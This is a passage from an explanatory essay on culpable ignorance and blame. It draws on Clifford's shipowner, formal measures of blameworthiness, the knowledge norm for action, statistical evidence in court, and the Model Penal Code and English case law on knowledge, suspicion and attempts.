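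FitzPatrick rejects Ignorance. He supposes that Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, considers his own methods permissible. Potter may never have acted against his better judgment, but FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for his ignorance because he could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. Potter often heard objections to his methods and could understand them, but he dismissed them out of arrogance, laziness and other vices. FitzPatrick accepts Parity, so he would excuse people whose upbringing and society gave them no real chance to know better.

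The philosopher Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to do what they see no reason to do, and Potter saw no reason to question his own views. FitzPatrick convincingly replies that Potter, as a businessman, would never have based his forecasts on a single group of analysts with a vested interest, so he already understood why it was unwise to listen only to people who profited from agreeing with him. The same reply applies to the shipowner. He would surely not have bought a ship because he trusted in Providence, so he had the standards he needed and failed to use them.

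Nomy Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman think blame depends on how much concern for other people an act shows. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows no regard for the slave's interests, whatever he believes about slavery. They reject Awareness because he can be to blame without thinking he is doing wrong, and Parity because his ignorance of morality does not excuse him. They also reject Acts in cases of moral ignorance, since he is to blame whether or not the ignorance is his fault. Harman rejects Ignorance too, because she thinks a moral belief can itself show too little concern for others. Critics reply that it is unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to do better.

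Philosophers who take this approach usually still require the agent to be aware of the facts. The owner thought the ship was safe when it sailed, so sending it did not in itself show indifference to the passengers. But talking himself out of an overhaul did, because he cared more about the expense than about finding out whether they would be safe. The careless anaesthetist is harder to judge. She may have misread the chart because she did not care enough to check it, or because she was tired, even though she cares a great deal.

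George Sher would blame some people who neither knew they were doing wrong nor showed a lack of concern. In his example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. This time a dispute at the school keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is to blame because she should have remembered the dog and was capable of doing so, and because her lapse came from features of her psychology, such as her devotion to her children. He rejects Acts and Awareness because he thinks she can be to blame for a lapse she never noticed, even if she was not to blame for anything earlier.

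Sher's view has two weaknesses. It is hard to say whether Alessandra could have remembered, because that depends on how often she would remember in similar situations and on which situations count as similar. And if her lapse shows nothing bad about what she values, it isn't obvious why causing it should make her deserve blame. The shipowner is much more clearly to blame than Alessandra, because he had the evidence and chose to set it aside.

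### The probabilities an agent should have had

The formal measures of blame can handle careless beliefs by using the probabilities the agent should have had instead of the ones it had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent's beliefs are reasonable, but would make this substitution for a drinker who thinks he is safe to drive or a doctor too lazy to read a drug's warnings.

Suppose the shipowner thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the ship is unsound, but his evidence supports a probability of 0.4. The ship is certain to sink if it is unsound and not overhauled; otherwise it is certain to arrive. A safe voyage is worth 10, or 8 if he pays for an overhaul first, and a sinking is worth −100. The expected value of sending the ship without an overhaul is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 using his own probability, and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 using the one his evidence supports. The expected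 value of overhauling it first is 8 either way.

The degree of blame in the table is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern define it. Blameworthiness is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. Here *N* is 10 and an overhaul costs 2, which together multiply each blameworthiness figure by 0.8.

| Probability that the ship is unsound | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Better to send her as she is? |
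|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (his own) | 0.01 | 0.008 | yes |
| 0.4 (on his evidence) | 0.4 | 0.32 | no |
| 1 (if an inspection had found rot) | 1 | 0.8 | no |
| 0 (if an inspection had found her sound) | 0 | 0 | yes |

On the reasonable probability he is forty times as much to blame, and he loses the excuse that he did what was best.

The last two rows matter because "the probabilities he should have had" can mean either the ones his evidence already supported or the ones he would have had after looking further. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known about the side effects and therefore should have tested the patient's blood pressure. The test would have shown that it was high, so the doctor's degree of blame is high.

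In the shipowner's case, an inspection would have put the probability at 1 if the ship was unsound and 0 if she was sound. If we judge him by that result, he is completely to blame in the first case and not at all in the second, although he behaved the same way in both. This brings back outcome luck, which Clifford wanted to exclude. The figure of 0.4 seems better for judging what he did, because it is the same in both cases and is the weighted average of the other two (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4).

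Neither reading determines whether an agent is at fault for having the wrong probabilities. FitzPatrick mentions a doctor who ought to have known about a side effect because a journal supplement described it, but whose nurse had accidentally thrown the supplement away. If we use the probabilities in the supplement, the doctor is as much to blame as a doctor who was too lazy to read it, but not if we use her own. Both measures work equally well with either set of probabilities, so we still have to decide what she could reasonably have been expected to find out.

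### Obligations that depend on knowledge

One could also say that ignorant agents need no excuse because they had no obligation. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe Uma, a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma doesn't know this, so she has no obligation to treat him. Once Sam's daughter Ann tells her, she does.

In their model, a *global history* lists every event so far, and an agent's *local history* lists only the events that the agent observed. An agent cannot distinguish two global histories if its local history is the same in both. Before Ann's visit, Uma's local history fits some global histories in which Sam is ill and others in which he is well. If the model contains no histories in which Ann lies, her message rules out the histories in which Sam is well, and Uma knows that he is ill.

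This describes Uma's position well, but it also suggests a way to avoid obligations. If Uma saw Ann coming and hid, she would never acquire the obligation to treat Sam. Pacuit and colleagues do not think ignorance always prevents an obligation. They say that if Mary has a heart attack while she is a hospital patient, the hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times. The difference seems to be that patients are entitled to expect a hospital to monitor them, while Sam isn't entitled to expect Uma to check on her neighbours. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, explains such judgments by the legitimate expectations people have of one another, some of which come from shared practices.

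### What would a logic of inquiry need?

A logic could not simply represent the hospital's duty as an obligation to know that Mary is having a heart attack. Knowledge is factive, so the hospital can know this only if she is having one. The rule that an obligation extends to whatever it entails, which also caused trouble for the mine rescuers, then implies that Mary ought to be having a heart attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* gives Lennart Åqvist's original example, in which a guard ought to know that someone is robbing the bank, and so it ought to be the case that someone is robbing it.

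One solution is to say that the hospital has a duty to find out *whether* Mary is having a heart attack. The hospital then ought to either know that she is or know that she isn't. It follows only that she ought to be either having one or not having one, which is harmless.

The logic would also need to include inquiry as an action. Suppose the shipowner can have the ship inspected at a cost of 0.5 and then overhaul her only if she is unsound. If the probability that she is unsound is 0.4, this is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.7, which is better than an immediate overhaul. If it is 0.01, inspection is worth 9.48, compared with 8.9 for sending her as she is. So he ought to have had her inspected even on his own probability, and he was excused only because the table left out this option.

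The owner can recover the excuse by convincing himself more thoroughly, because once he thinks the probability is below about 0.005, an inspection is no longer worth the cost. If the duty to inquire depends on an owner's own probabilities, the owners who have deceived themselves most therefore escape it. To prevent this, the logic must include probabilities based on the evidence, which would also distinguish the careless anaesthetist from the misled one.

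A rule that agents ought to do only what they know to be best cannot replace these probabilities. Inspecting a sound ship wastes money, so an owner who cannot tell whether the ship is sound does not know that inspecting it is best.

The expected-value test can also limit how much inquiry is necessary. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that telling people to question all their beliefs is poor advice, and that telling them to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. Rosen's trespasser could have checked the property records before his walk, but Rosen thinks ordinary prudence required him only to watch for signs. The test gives the same result if visiting the records office is a lot of trouble and walking across someone's land does little harm.

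Logicians have worked more on how information creates obligations than on the obligation to look for information. Grossi and colleagues (2021) start from the example of Uma and Sam and give a logic in which new information can change what an agent ought to do. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) notes that there are still few systematic combinations of the logics of knowledge and obligation.

Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, treat ignorance itself as the excuse. They follow the philosopher Rik Peels, who thinks that ignorance excuses people completely only if they believe the opposite of the truth or have never considered the matter. Peels would not be to blame for giving his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac had secretly poisoned. But if he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate nearby, and noticed that the bar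 was open, he would be partly to blame. In the logic, an agent is excusably ignorant of φ if φ is true but false in every other state the agent considers. The news adds a state in which the chocolate is poisoned, so the agent is no longer excusably ignorant.

The shipowner goes in the opposite direction. At first he considers the possibility that the ship is unsound, so he has no full excuse. Once he has talked himself out of it, he satisfies the formula for excusable ignorance, because its truth does not depend on how he came to be ignorant. Pacuit and colleagues' model can't describe his change of mind, because its agents remember everything they have seen and lose no knowledge. A logic that could trace his blame would have to let agents give up a doubt without new evidence, and would have to keep a record that they once had it.

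## Is high probability enough to act on, or to blame someone?

The shipowner relied on his ship being sound when he sent it to sea. Anyone who blames him for the deaths relies on his having had doubts and talked himself out of them. Neither the shipowner nor his accuser can be certain. Philosophers have asked what an agent needs to rely on a fact, and what an accuser needs to blame the agent. A probability high enough to act on may not be high enough to blame someone.

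### A lottery ticket for a penny

Suppose you hold one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize, and someone offers you a penny for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so you will get nothing if you keep it and a penny if you sell it, and you should therefore sell. The reasoning is absurd, although its first premise has a probability of 0.9999. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, think the mistake is that you do not know the ticket will lose. They defend a principle that amounts to this:

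*If the best option depends on whether p is true, an agent may treat p as a reason for acting if and only if it knows that p.*

On a rival view, agents need only maximise expected value using their own probabilities. This also explains why you should keep the ticket. Its expected value is $5,000/10,000, or 50 cents, so selling it for a penny loses 49 cents on average.

Expected value ranks acts without assessing the reasons for them. Suppose someone offers you $5 for a lottery ticket that is worth $2 on average. You should sell, but Hawthorne and Stanley think "it will lose" is a bad reason to sell. Similarly, a surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation, but her reason should be that the risk is worth taking, not that the patient will not die.

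Hawthorne and Stanley think expected value determines what is rational to do, as long as the probabilities are based on everything the agent knows, and anything the agent knows has probability 1. In one of their examples, a driver at a fork in the road has asked five people the way to a restaurant, and three of them said it was on the left. She may not treat the restaurant's being on the left as a reason, because she doesn't know that it is, but she knows what the five people told her, and that is a good enough reason to turn left.

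Schulz (2022), in *Partial Reliance*, reports Stephen Schiffer's objection that people often reason perfectly well from premises they do not know. Someone may take an umbrella because she is 40% confident that it will rain. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she can act on her knowledge that rain is fairly likely. If she rushed out without knowing even that, they think she broke the norm for an understandable reason. This is unconvincing, because taking an umbrella in a hurry doesn't seem to be a lapse.

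Their probabilities are still useful for judging the shipowner. He learned nothing new by telling himself that Providence would protect the passengers. Given what he knew, the probability that the ship was unsound stayed at 0.4 however confident he became, and sending it without an overhaul was still the wrong choice.

### Reasonable mistakes and reckless knowledge

Under Hawthorne and Stanley's principle, nobody may treat a falsehood as a reason, however good the evidence for it, because only truths can be known. If the misled anaesthetist trusts the chart completely and reasons from the false belief that her patient has fasted, she violates the principle, even though she seems to have reasoned just as she should.

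Hawthorne and Stanley reply that someone with every reason to think she knows has an excuse. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, says the same about belief, because he thinks only knowledge fully justifies a belief. He compares a mistaken believer to someone who promises to return a borrowed book but has it stolen. She has broken her promise, although she did her best and has an excellent excuse.

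Williamson distinguishes three norms. A *primary* norm applies to acts or beliefs, such as the norm of believing only what one knows. The *secondary* norm is to be disposed to comply with the primary one. The *tertiary* norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do. Someone who complies with the tertiary norm typically has a good excuse for breaking the primary one.

Of the two anaesthetists who gave the anaesthetic by mistake, the misled one complies with the tertiary norm, since a careful colleague would have trusted the same chart. The careless one misread a correct chart, which someone disposed to rely only on knowledge would probably not have done. The norms therefore distinguish two agents whom Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic could not. But Williamson warns that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture what is excusable.

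Jessica Brown has criticised this use of excuses, because people who reason well from misleading evidence seem to deserve more than an excuse. Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, defends the knowledge view against her. Williamson argues that meeting the tertiary norm only excuses a belief, and he relies on examples of beliefs that meet the norm but still seem unjustified. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that these beliefs do not meet the norm when it is stated carefully, so Williamson needs another argument. Both sides agree that the misled anaesthetist is not to blame, and they disagree only about whether she fell short of a norm.

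Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a case in which they think a justified belief is not even an excuse. Hannah's husband goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries, and then he comes back. They think he could fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing he was dead. But his complaint may depend on what spouses in particular owe each other, and it is hard to see how the same rule would apply to surgeons or drivers.

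A different problem is that high stakes can make it reckless to rely on something one knows. Suppose a nurse has read the correct label on a vial and, by everyday standards, knows that it holds medicine. She could confirm this with a ten-second test. If her knowledge gives "the vial holds medicine" probability 1, the test wastes ten seconds, even though a mistake would kill the patient. On ordinary probabilities, the test is clearly worthwhile. Suppose one such label in 100,000 is wrong, a death has the value −1,000,000, and losing ten seconds has the value −1. Testing then prevents an average loss of 10 in exchange for a loss of 1.

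Hawthorne and Stanley suggest two replies. One is that the nurse loses her knowledge when more is at stake. Then she would know what is in the vial if a mistake would cause a rash, but not if it would cause a death, although she has read the same label in both cases. The other reply is that she would be right to skip the test but would show a dangerous habit, since she would also skip it when the label was wrong. This explains why we would criticise her, but it still implies that skipping the test was the right choice. According to Gao's *Against the iterated knowledge account of high-stakes cases*, Williamson has suggested that such people know the fact but do not know that they know it. Gao objects that this has counterintuitive implications about what is appropriate when the stakes are high.

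Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, adds that scientists properly rely on theories they believe to be false but accurate enough for their purposes. A defender of the knowledge norm could answer that the scientists are relying on the theories' accuracy, which they do know about. Answers of this kind keep the norm by replacing the agent's natural reason with a more guarded one. It seems simpler to accept that a probability is enough to act on if it fits the evidence.

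### A stolen phone

Suppose you leave your phone in a seminar room with Jake and Barbara, and one of them steals it. Your only evidence about which of them did it is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is 10/11, or about 0.91. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak thinks you should bet on Jake if only money is at stake, but should not believe he did it, and so should not blame him.

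Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but a witness who is right nine times in ten tells you she saw Jake take yours. The probability that he took it is 0.9, slightly lower than before. But Buchak thinks you can now reasonably believe that he did it.

If belief were just a probability above some threshold, you could not believe Jake is guilty on the witness's evidence without also believing it on the statistic, which makes his guilt even more likely. The witness's evidence is also no harder to overturn. If a second witness, just as reliable, said that Barbara took the phone, the probability that Jake did would fall to about 0.53 in the case with the statistic and to 0.5 in the case with the first witness. Buchak makes the same point with a pair of cases about buses.

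For Buchak, what matters is how the evidence is connected to the theft. Stealing the phone could cause a witness to report Jake, or make him look guilty, but it could not cause him to be a man. Probabilities alone are generally not enough to distinguish causes from correlations, so she concludes that we cannot define rational belief in terms of probabilities.

She then argues that we blame people only if we believe (or know) that they did wrong, and that we blame them in proportion to how bad it was. If you are 99% sure that someone stole a chocolate bar, you may feel slightly indignant. If you are only 20% sure that someone stole from a hungry orphan, you should not feel indignant at all, even if that theft is a hundred times as bad and so has an expected badness of 0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 0.99 for the chocolate bar.

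People sometimes blame less when they are unsure, as when a colleague misses a meeting but may have had a good reason. Buchak suggests comparing this with how we feel about a colleague who arrived late and definitely had no excuse. If partial confidence only reduced the amount of blame, the two attitudes could be identical. If they still differ, we may be blaming the absent colleague while doubting whether we should.

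Someone who wants to do without belief could treat blaming as a choice with an expected value. Suppose blaming a guilty person is worth 1, blaming an innocent person is worth −9, and blaming nobody is worth 0. If *c* is the probability of guilt, the expected value of blaming is *c* − 9(1 − *c*), or 10*c* − 9. For Jake, that is about 0.09 given the statistic and 0 given the witness's word. The case for blaming him is therefore stronger on the statistic, the opposite of Buchak's verdict.

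One could subtract a penalty for blaming people on statistics alone. With a penalty of 0.5, we would not blame Jake, but we would still blame someone whose probability of guilt is above 0.95. Buchak objects that no probability is high enough, so even if 99.9% of people like you steal, nobody may blame you for stealing on that basis. A penalty of 1 would rule out such blame in this example, because 10*c* − 10 is never positive. But the penalty would have to be larger for crimes where blaming the guilty matters more. If we always set it high enough to rule out blame, we have assumed the rule we were trying to explain.

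Buchak does not object to acting on statistics in general. She imagines a doctor who chooses between two drugs based on how common a harmless condition is in the patient's group. This seems right, because the doctor is not judging the patient's character. But it seems wrong for a police officer to stop more drivers from one group because statistics show that they are more often impaired on that road, even if doing so makes the road safer.

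### Prisoners and gatecrashers

Statistics raise the same problem in court. The legal scholar Charles Nesson devised a case in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. One takes no part, but nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner is therefore 99% likely to be guilty. If that is enough to convict one, it is enough to convict all 100, and the court would then know that it had convicted an innocent man.

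Martin Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* quotes Thomas Starkie, who objected in 1824 that convicting on any probability short of certainty would mean that "an innocent man should be sacrificed for the sake of punishing the rest". This cannot be the whole objection. Suppose 100 unrelated defendants each face witness evidence that makes their guilt 99% likely. If the courts convict them all, they will convict one innocent person on average, just as in the prisoners case, and there is a 63% chance that they will convict at least one, but few people would therefore refuse to convict them.

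In L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, a thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in and no one has a ticket to show. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. Civil courts are supposed to ask only whether a claim is more likely to be true than false, and the probability that this spectator did not pay is 0.501. The organisers could therefore win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had paid. Yet a court that wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible should let them, since ruling for every spectator would produce 501 mistakes rather than 499.

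Real courts are usually reluctant to rely on such evidence. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, describes a driver in Massachusetts who swerved into a parked car in 1941 to avoid a bus. She did not see the bus clearly, but only one company ran a line on that street, so it probably owned the bus. The courts rejected her claim against the company. But in 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage that a truck had caused, because the truck was yellow with a Hertz logo and Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith doubts that the evidence against Hertz was purely statistical.

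### Why statistics might not be enough

Lewis Ross surveys philosophers' explanations. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the truth. Clayton Littlejohn and Sarah Moss argue that bare statistics cannot provide the knowledge that a verdict requires. The formal definition of knowledge supports part of this. An accuser who has only the statistic does not know that a particular prisoner is guilty, because the accuser cannot distinguish the state in which that prisoner attacked the guard from the one in which he stood aside.

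However, the same definition implies that nobody can know that Jake took the phone from the word of a witness who is wrong one time in ten. To explain why her testimony differs from a statistic, Littlejohn and Moss need an everyday standard on which people can gain knowledge from fallible witnesses. Smith notes that Williamson's theory could then explain the difference. If you learn from the witness that Jake took the phone, his guilt becomes part of your evidence and has probability 1, which no statistic could give it. Smith doubts that this would help in court, where explicit rules determine what counts as evidence.

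Smith's own view is that evidence should make error abnormal, meaning that an error would need an explanation. If a witness says that Jake took the phone and he did not, something must explain her false statement. She may have lied, or seen someone who looked like him. If a prisoner turns out to be the one who did not attack the guard, no explanation is needed, because we already knew that one of the prisoners did not. Smith applies this standard to private beliefs as well, and thinks that believing someone guilty on statistics alone does them an injustice even if the believer tells nobody.

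Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample and argues that normality cannot explain our reluctance to rely on statistics. *Justification knowledge and normality* (2020) objects that Smith's view gives the wrong result for authors who believe every claim in their book but admit in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Similarly, suppose a judge has convicted 300 people, each on evidence that makes guilt 99% likely and a mistake abnormal. A mistake anywhere in the list would be abnormal, so on Smith's view she may believe that all 300 are guilty, even though the probability of this is about 0.05 if the cases are independent.

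Elizabeth Jackson connects the difference between belief and probability to which possibilities of error are salient. A statistic that 99 of 100 prisoners were guilty draws attention to the innocent one, whereas a witness's report does not draw attention to the ways she could be wrong. This may describe how people react, but an accuser could make the possibility of a witness's error salient just by mentioning it, and that should not be enough to clear a thief.

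Other writers think the intuition is mistaken. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. The stolen phone case gives this some support. Over 1,000 such thefts, blaming the man every time would blame 91 innocent people, while relying on the witness would blame 100. But all 91 would be men, and every woman who stole a phone would escape blame. Buchak calls blaming people on such a basis repugnant. Unfairness between groups cannot be the whole explanation, though, because convicting all the prisoners still seems wrong even though they do not differ in any such way.

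*Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* (2023) shows that the problem can be stated in terms of probability. The question is whether to consider only how likely guilt is given all the evidence, or also how much more likely the evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent. The witness is nine times as likely to name Jake if he took the phone as if he did not (0.9 compared with 0.1). A guilty prisoner is no more likely to have been in the yard than the innocent one, because they were all there. If we required both a high probability of guilt and evidence that is more likely if the person is guilty, we would blame Jake on the witness's word but would not blame any of the prisoners.

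The rule does not exclude every suspect statistic. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and commits half of all thefts. A thief is then about fifty times as likely as anyone else to belong to the group, which would make membership stronger evidence than the witness's word. To exclude it, we have to add that stealing does not cause people to belong to the group, so the account needs causation after all, as Buchak's argument suggests.

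### Whose probabilities?

In the phone and prisoner cases, the accuser is unsure who did what. Buchak's argument doesn't affect the measures of Chockler and Halpern, or of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which use the agent's probabilities rather than the accuser's. An accuser who knows what the driver did and thought can accept that the driver's blameworthiness for hitting the slow truck is 0.98.

The calculation goes wrong if the accuser also multiplies by the probability that the agent did it. Suppose killing the guard deserves a blame of 1. Each prisoner would get 0.99, including the innocent one. The total of 99 is correct, but every individual figure is wrong, since 99 prisoners deserve 1 and the other deserves 0. An accuser should first settle whether a particular prisoner took part, and work out how much blame he deserves only if he did. A formal account of blame therefore needs a separate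 condition on what the accuser believes or knows.

That condition also has to cover the agent's state of mind. Clifford could not have blamed the shipowner merely because he knew that most owners who lose old ships had doubts about them, just as nobody may blame a driver for speeding merely because most cars that crash were speeding.

However, Buchak's kind of belief would be the wrong test to apply to the agent. Suppose a nurse knows that 99 of the 100 vials in a box hold poison. She gives a patient one at random, and the patient dies. If bare statistics do not support belief, she may have believed only that the vial very probably held poison. A definition of responsibility that required her to believe she was killing the patient would then clear her. But she is plainly to blame, because she knew how great the risk was, even though the same 99% would not justify blaming a prisoner from the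 yard.

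## How does criminal law grade knowledge, belief and risk?

A court trying the nurse who gave a vial from the box with 99 poisoned ones could ask how aware she was of the danger and whether she had a good reason to risk it, without having to decide whether she believed, in Buchak's sense, that she was killing her patient. Writers on the logic of responsibility often take these two questions from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, drafted in 1962 as a pattern for American states to copy. The Code is not itself law, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, writes that it has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability.

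### Four states of mind

Under section 2.02 of the Code, the prosecution must prove a state of mind for each element of an offence. An element can be a result, such as a death, or a circumstance, such as a vial's holding poison. There are four grades:

- *Purposely*: the person's conscious object is to cause the result. For a circumstance, it is enough if the person is aware of it, or "believes or hopes" that it exists.
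- *Knowingly*: the person is aware that the circumstance exists, or is aware that the act is "practically certain" to cause the result.
- *Recklessly*: the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- *Negligently*: the person should be aware of such a risk but is not, in a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

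If a statute names no grade, recklessness is the minimum. A higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one.

A person can act purposely however unlikely the harm is, so the grades do not simply follow its probability. If a gunman wants to kill someone and does, he has killed purposely, even if he fired from so far away that he had only a 1% chance of hitting. Because purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, the Code treats him as if he had been practically certain of killing. Read literally, the Code also lets a buyer who merely hopes that a watch is stolen satisfy a requirement that he know it is stolen.

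The Code sets no numerical threshold for knowledge of a result, so one could argue about whether the nurse's 99% makes death practically certain. If it does not, she is still reckless, because she knew the risk and had no reason to take it.

Recklessness cannot be defined by a fixed threshold of probability. A surgeon may operate with a 0.5 chance of killing a patient who would otherwise certainly die. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shooter, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a friend and pulls the trigger for fun takes a risk of only 1/6, but nothing justifies it. Comparing expected values gives the right answer in both cases. The comparison has to use the values of a law-abiding person, because otherwise people could make a risk justifiable by not caring about the victim.

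The words "gross deviation" also make the cutoff for the excuse based on expected value less sharp. If a death has the value −20, an anaesthetist who is 95% sure that her patient has fasted ought not to give the anaesthetic, but the expected value of giving it is only −0.05. If she is 50% sure, the expected value is −9.5. A jury could find that giving the anaesthetic was a gross deviation in the second case but not in the first.

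Negligence applies to people who were unaware of the risk, as Clifford's shipowner was by the time his ship sailed. The Code judges his failure to see the risk in light of "the circumstances known to him", which suggests using the probability his evidence supported rather than what an inspection would have found. He is therefore negligent. If he had sent the ship while he still had doubts, he would have been reckless, so deceiving himself lowered his grade of culpability. A prosecutor could try to avoid this result by relying on his earlier decision not to pay for an overhaul, a legal form of tracing.

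### When a high probability counts as knowledge

Under section 2.02(7), a person knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, unless he "actually believes that it does not exist".

The Code's test for knowledge is close to threshold belief, though again it gives no number. Suppose a high probability means anything above 0.85, and a nurse is 90% sure that a vial holds poison. If it does, she knows it in the Code's sense, although she cannot rule out that it holds medicine. A person can be aware of a high probability that something is true when it is false, so the fact's truth is required only as a separate element of the offence.

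On the Code's wording, the nurse can knowingly give poison, know that poison kills, and yet not knowingly kill. Suppose the poison is certain to kill, and she gives the vial when she is 90% sure that it holds poison. She knows that it holds poison, because a high probability is enough for knowledge of a fact. But death is a result, and knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, which she lacks. Standard logics of knowledge rule out this combination, because in them an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.

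The exception for actual belief is harder to express. If belief is probability above some level of at least one half, nobody who gives a fact a probability of 0.9 can also believe that it does not exist, so the exception would never apply. The exception makes sense only if belief is something other than high probability, as Buchak argues, or if a person can be aware of what the evidence supports and still be convinced of the opposite. For example, a traveller might accept that nine in ten cars offered by strangers in a certain bar contain drugs, yet feel sure that his does not.

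Hong Kong's law gives such people less protection. Its Court of Final Appeal held in a money-laundering case that an honest but unreasonable belief that property was clean is no defence, according to Slaughter and May's *Court of Final Appeal clarifies the requisite mental element of money laundering* (2020).

### Does legal knowledge have to be true?

English judges have said explicitly that a person can know something only if it is true. In *Regina v Montila and Others* (2004), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that prosecutors in money-laundering cases must prove that the money really came from crime, because a person "cannot know that something is A when in fact it is B".

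Unlike knowledge, suspicion can be mistaken. The UK Supreme Court later considered the offence of taking part in an arrangement while knowing or suspecting that it helps another person keep criminal property. Read literally, the offence covers people whose suspicions are wrong, but the court held that the property must in fact be criminal. The requirement that the suspicion be true therefore comes entirely from the definition of the offence.

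In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide how sure a person must be that money came from crime to be guilty of conspiring to launder it. Abdul Rahman Saik ran a currency exchange office in London. According to the Law Gazette, the case against him was that he had changed large amounts of criminals' cash into foreign money. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy on the basis that he had only suspected where the cash came from. The conspiracy statute requires that conspirators "intend or know" the relevant facts. Lord Nicholls took knowledge to mean true belief, and Lord Brown pointed out that to suspect something is to believe only that it *may* be so. The House allowed Saik's appeal, with Baroness Hale dissenting.

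The Court of Appeal later described this as a change in how courts understood the law. Courts had assumed that conspiracy to launder money required the same state of mind as laundering it. After *Saik*, someone with reasonable grounds for suspicion could be guilty of laundering but not of agreeing to launder. Conspirators must know that the money is criminal if they have already identified it, or intend it to be criminal if they expect to receive it later.

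Suspicion requires much less than belief. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects a fact if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. The probability of such a possibility could be well below one half, so a person could suspect both that money is stolen and that it is not.

True belief is much weaker than knowledge in the formal sense, because it does not require the agent to rule anything out or even to have good evidence. *Knowledge, belief, and recklessness in criminal law* (2018), a post on a New Zealand law blog, doubts that true belief is a sound definition of knowledge and cites an example from Bertrand Russell. A man believes that the late prime minister's name began with a B. He is right, because the name was Bannerman, but he believes it only because he thinks the name was Balfour. Similarly, a courier who believes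 an unfounded rumour that his suitcase holds cocaine has a true belief if somebody has, by coincidence, hidden cocaine in it. Few philosophers would say he knows it is there, but it is hard to see why a court should acquit him.

Gledhill criticises New Zealand's courts for letting belief satisfy a statutory requirement of knowledge. He argues that legislators use "knowledge", "belief", "recklessness" and "suspicion" for different states of mind, and that courts should take them to mean knowledge when they write "knowledge".

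### A suitcase of snuff

False beliefs matter most in the law of attempts. While visiting India, a man called Shivpuri agreed to receive a suitcase of drugs in England and pass on the contents for £1,000. Officers arrested him in November 1982 as he went to deliver a package. He confessed that he had believed he was handling heroin or cannabis, but analysts found only snuff or similar harmless plant matter. In *Regina v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld his convictions for attempting to deal in and harbour prohibited drugs.

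Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people are guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something more than merely prepare for it, even if the facts make the offence impossible. The Act judges their intention as if the facts were as they believed. A year before *Shivpuri*, the House of Lords had acquitted Mrs Ryan, who bought a video recorder that she wrongly believed was stolen, because her purchase was "objectively innocent". Lord Bridge, who wrote one of the leading opinions in her case, admitted in *Shivpuri* that he had been wrong. Every failed attempt is innocent if one ignores what the person was trying to do. A man who stabs a bolster in a bed attempts murder if he thinks it is his enemy, but does nothing wrong if he knows it is a bolster.

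The rule seems right in the bolster case, but it also covers a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking he is stealing someone else's. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, had accepted that he and people like Mrs Ryan would be guilty in theory, but thought that nobody would prosecute them.

Like the man with the bolster, the poisoner whose vial was harmless attempted murder if she meant to kill.

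Suspicion is not enough for an attempt in England. In *Pace and Another v Regina* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed the appeals of two scrap metal merchants convicted of attempting to deal in stolen metal. The prosecution had relied on their suspicion that the metal was stolen. *Pace and Rogers and the Mens Rea of Criminal Attempt* (Child and Hunt, 2014) points out that the metal was not stolen. Nobody could have known that it was, so the prosecution could have proved belief at most. Under the approach of New Zealand's Supreme Court, however, recklessness can be enough for an attempt if it is enough for the full offence.

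The conspiracy statute also covers agreements to commit crimes that the facts make impossible, and the Court of Appeal still quoted that rule as the law in *Nigel Rush and Anor v R* (2026). The rule fits awkwardly with *Saik*. Suppose two people agree to launder a particular bag of cash that they wrongly think is stolen. They can't know that it is stolen, so a court could convict them only by finding that they *intended* it to be stolen.

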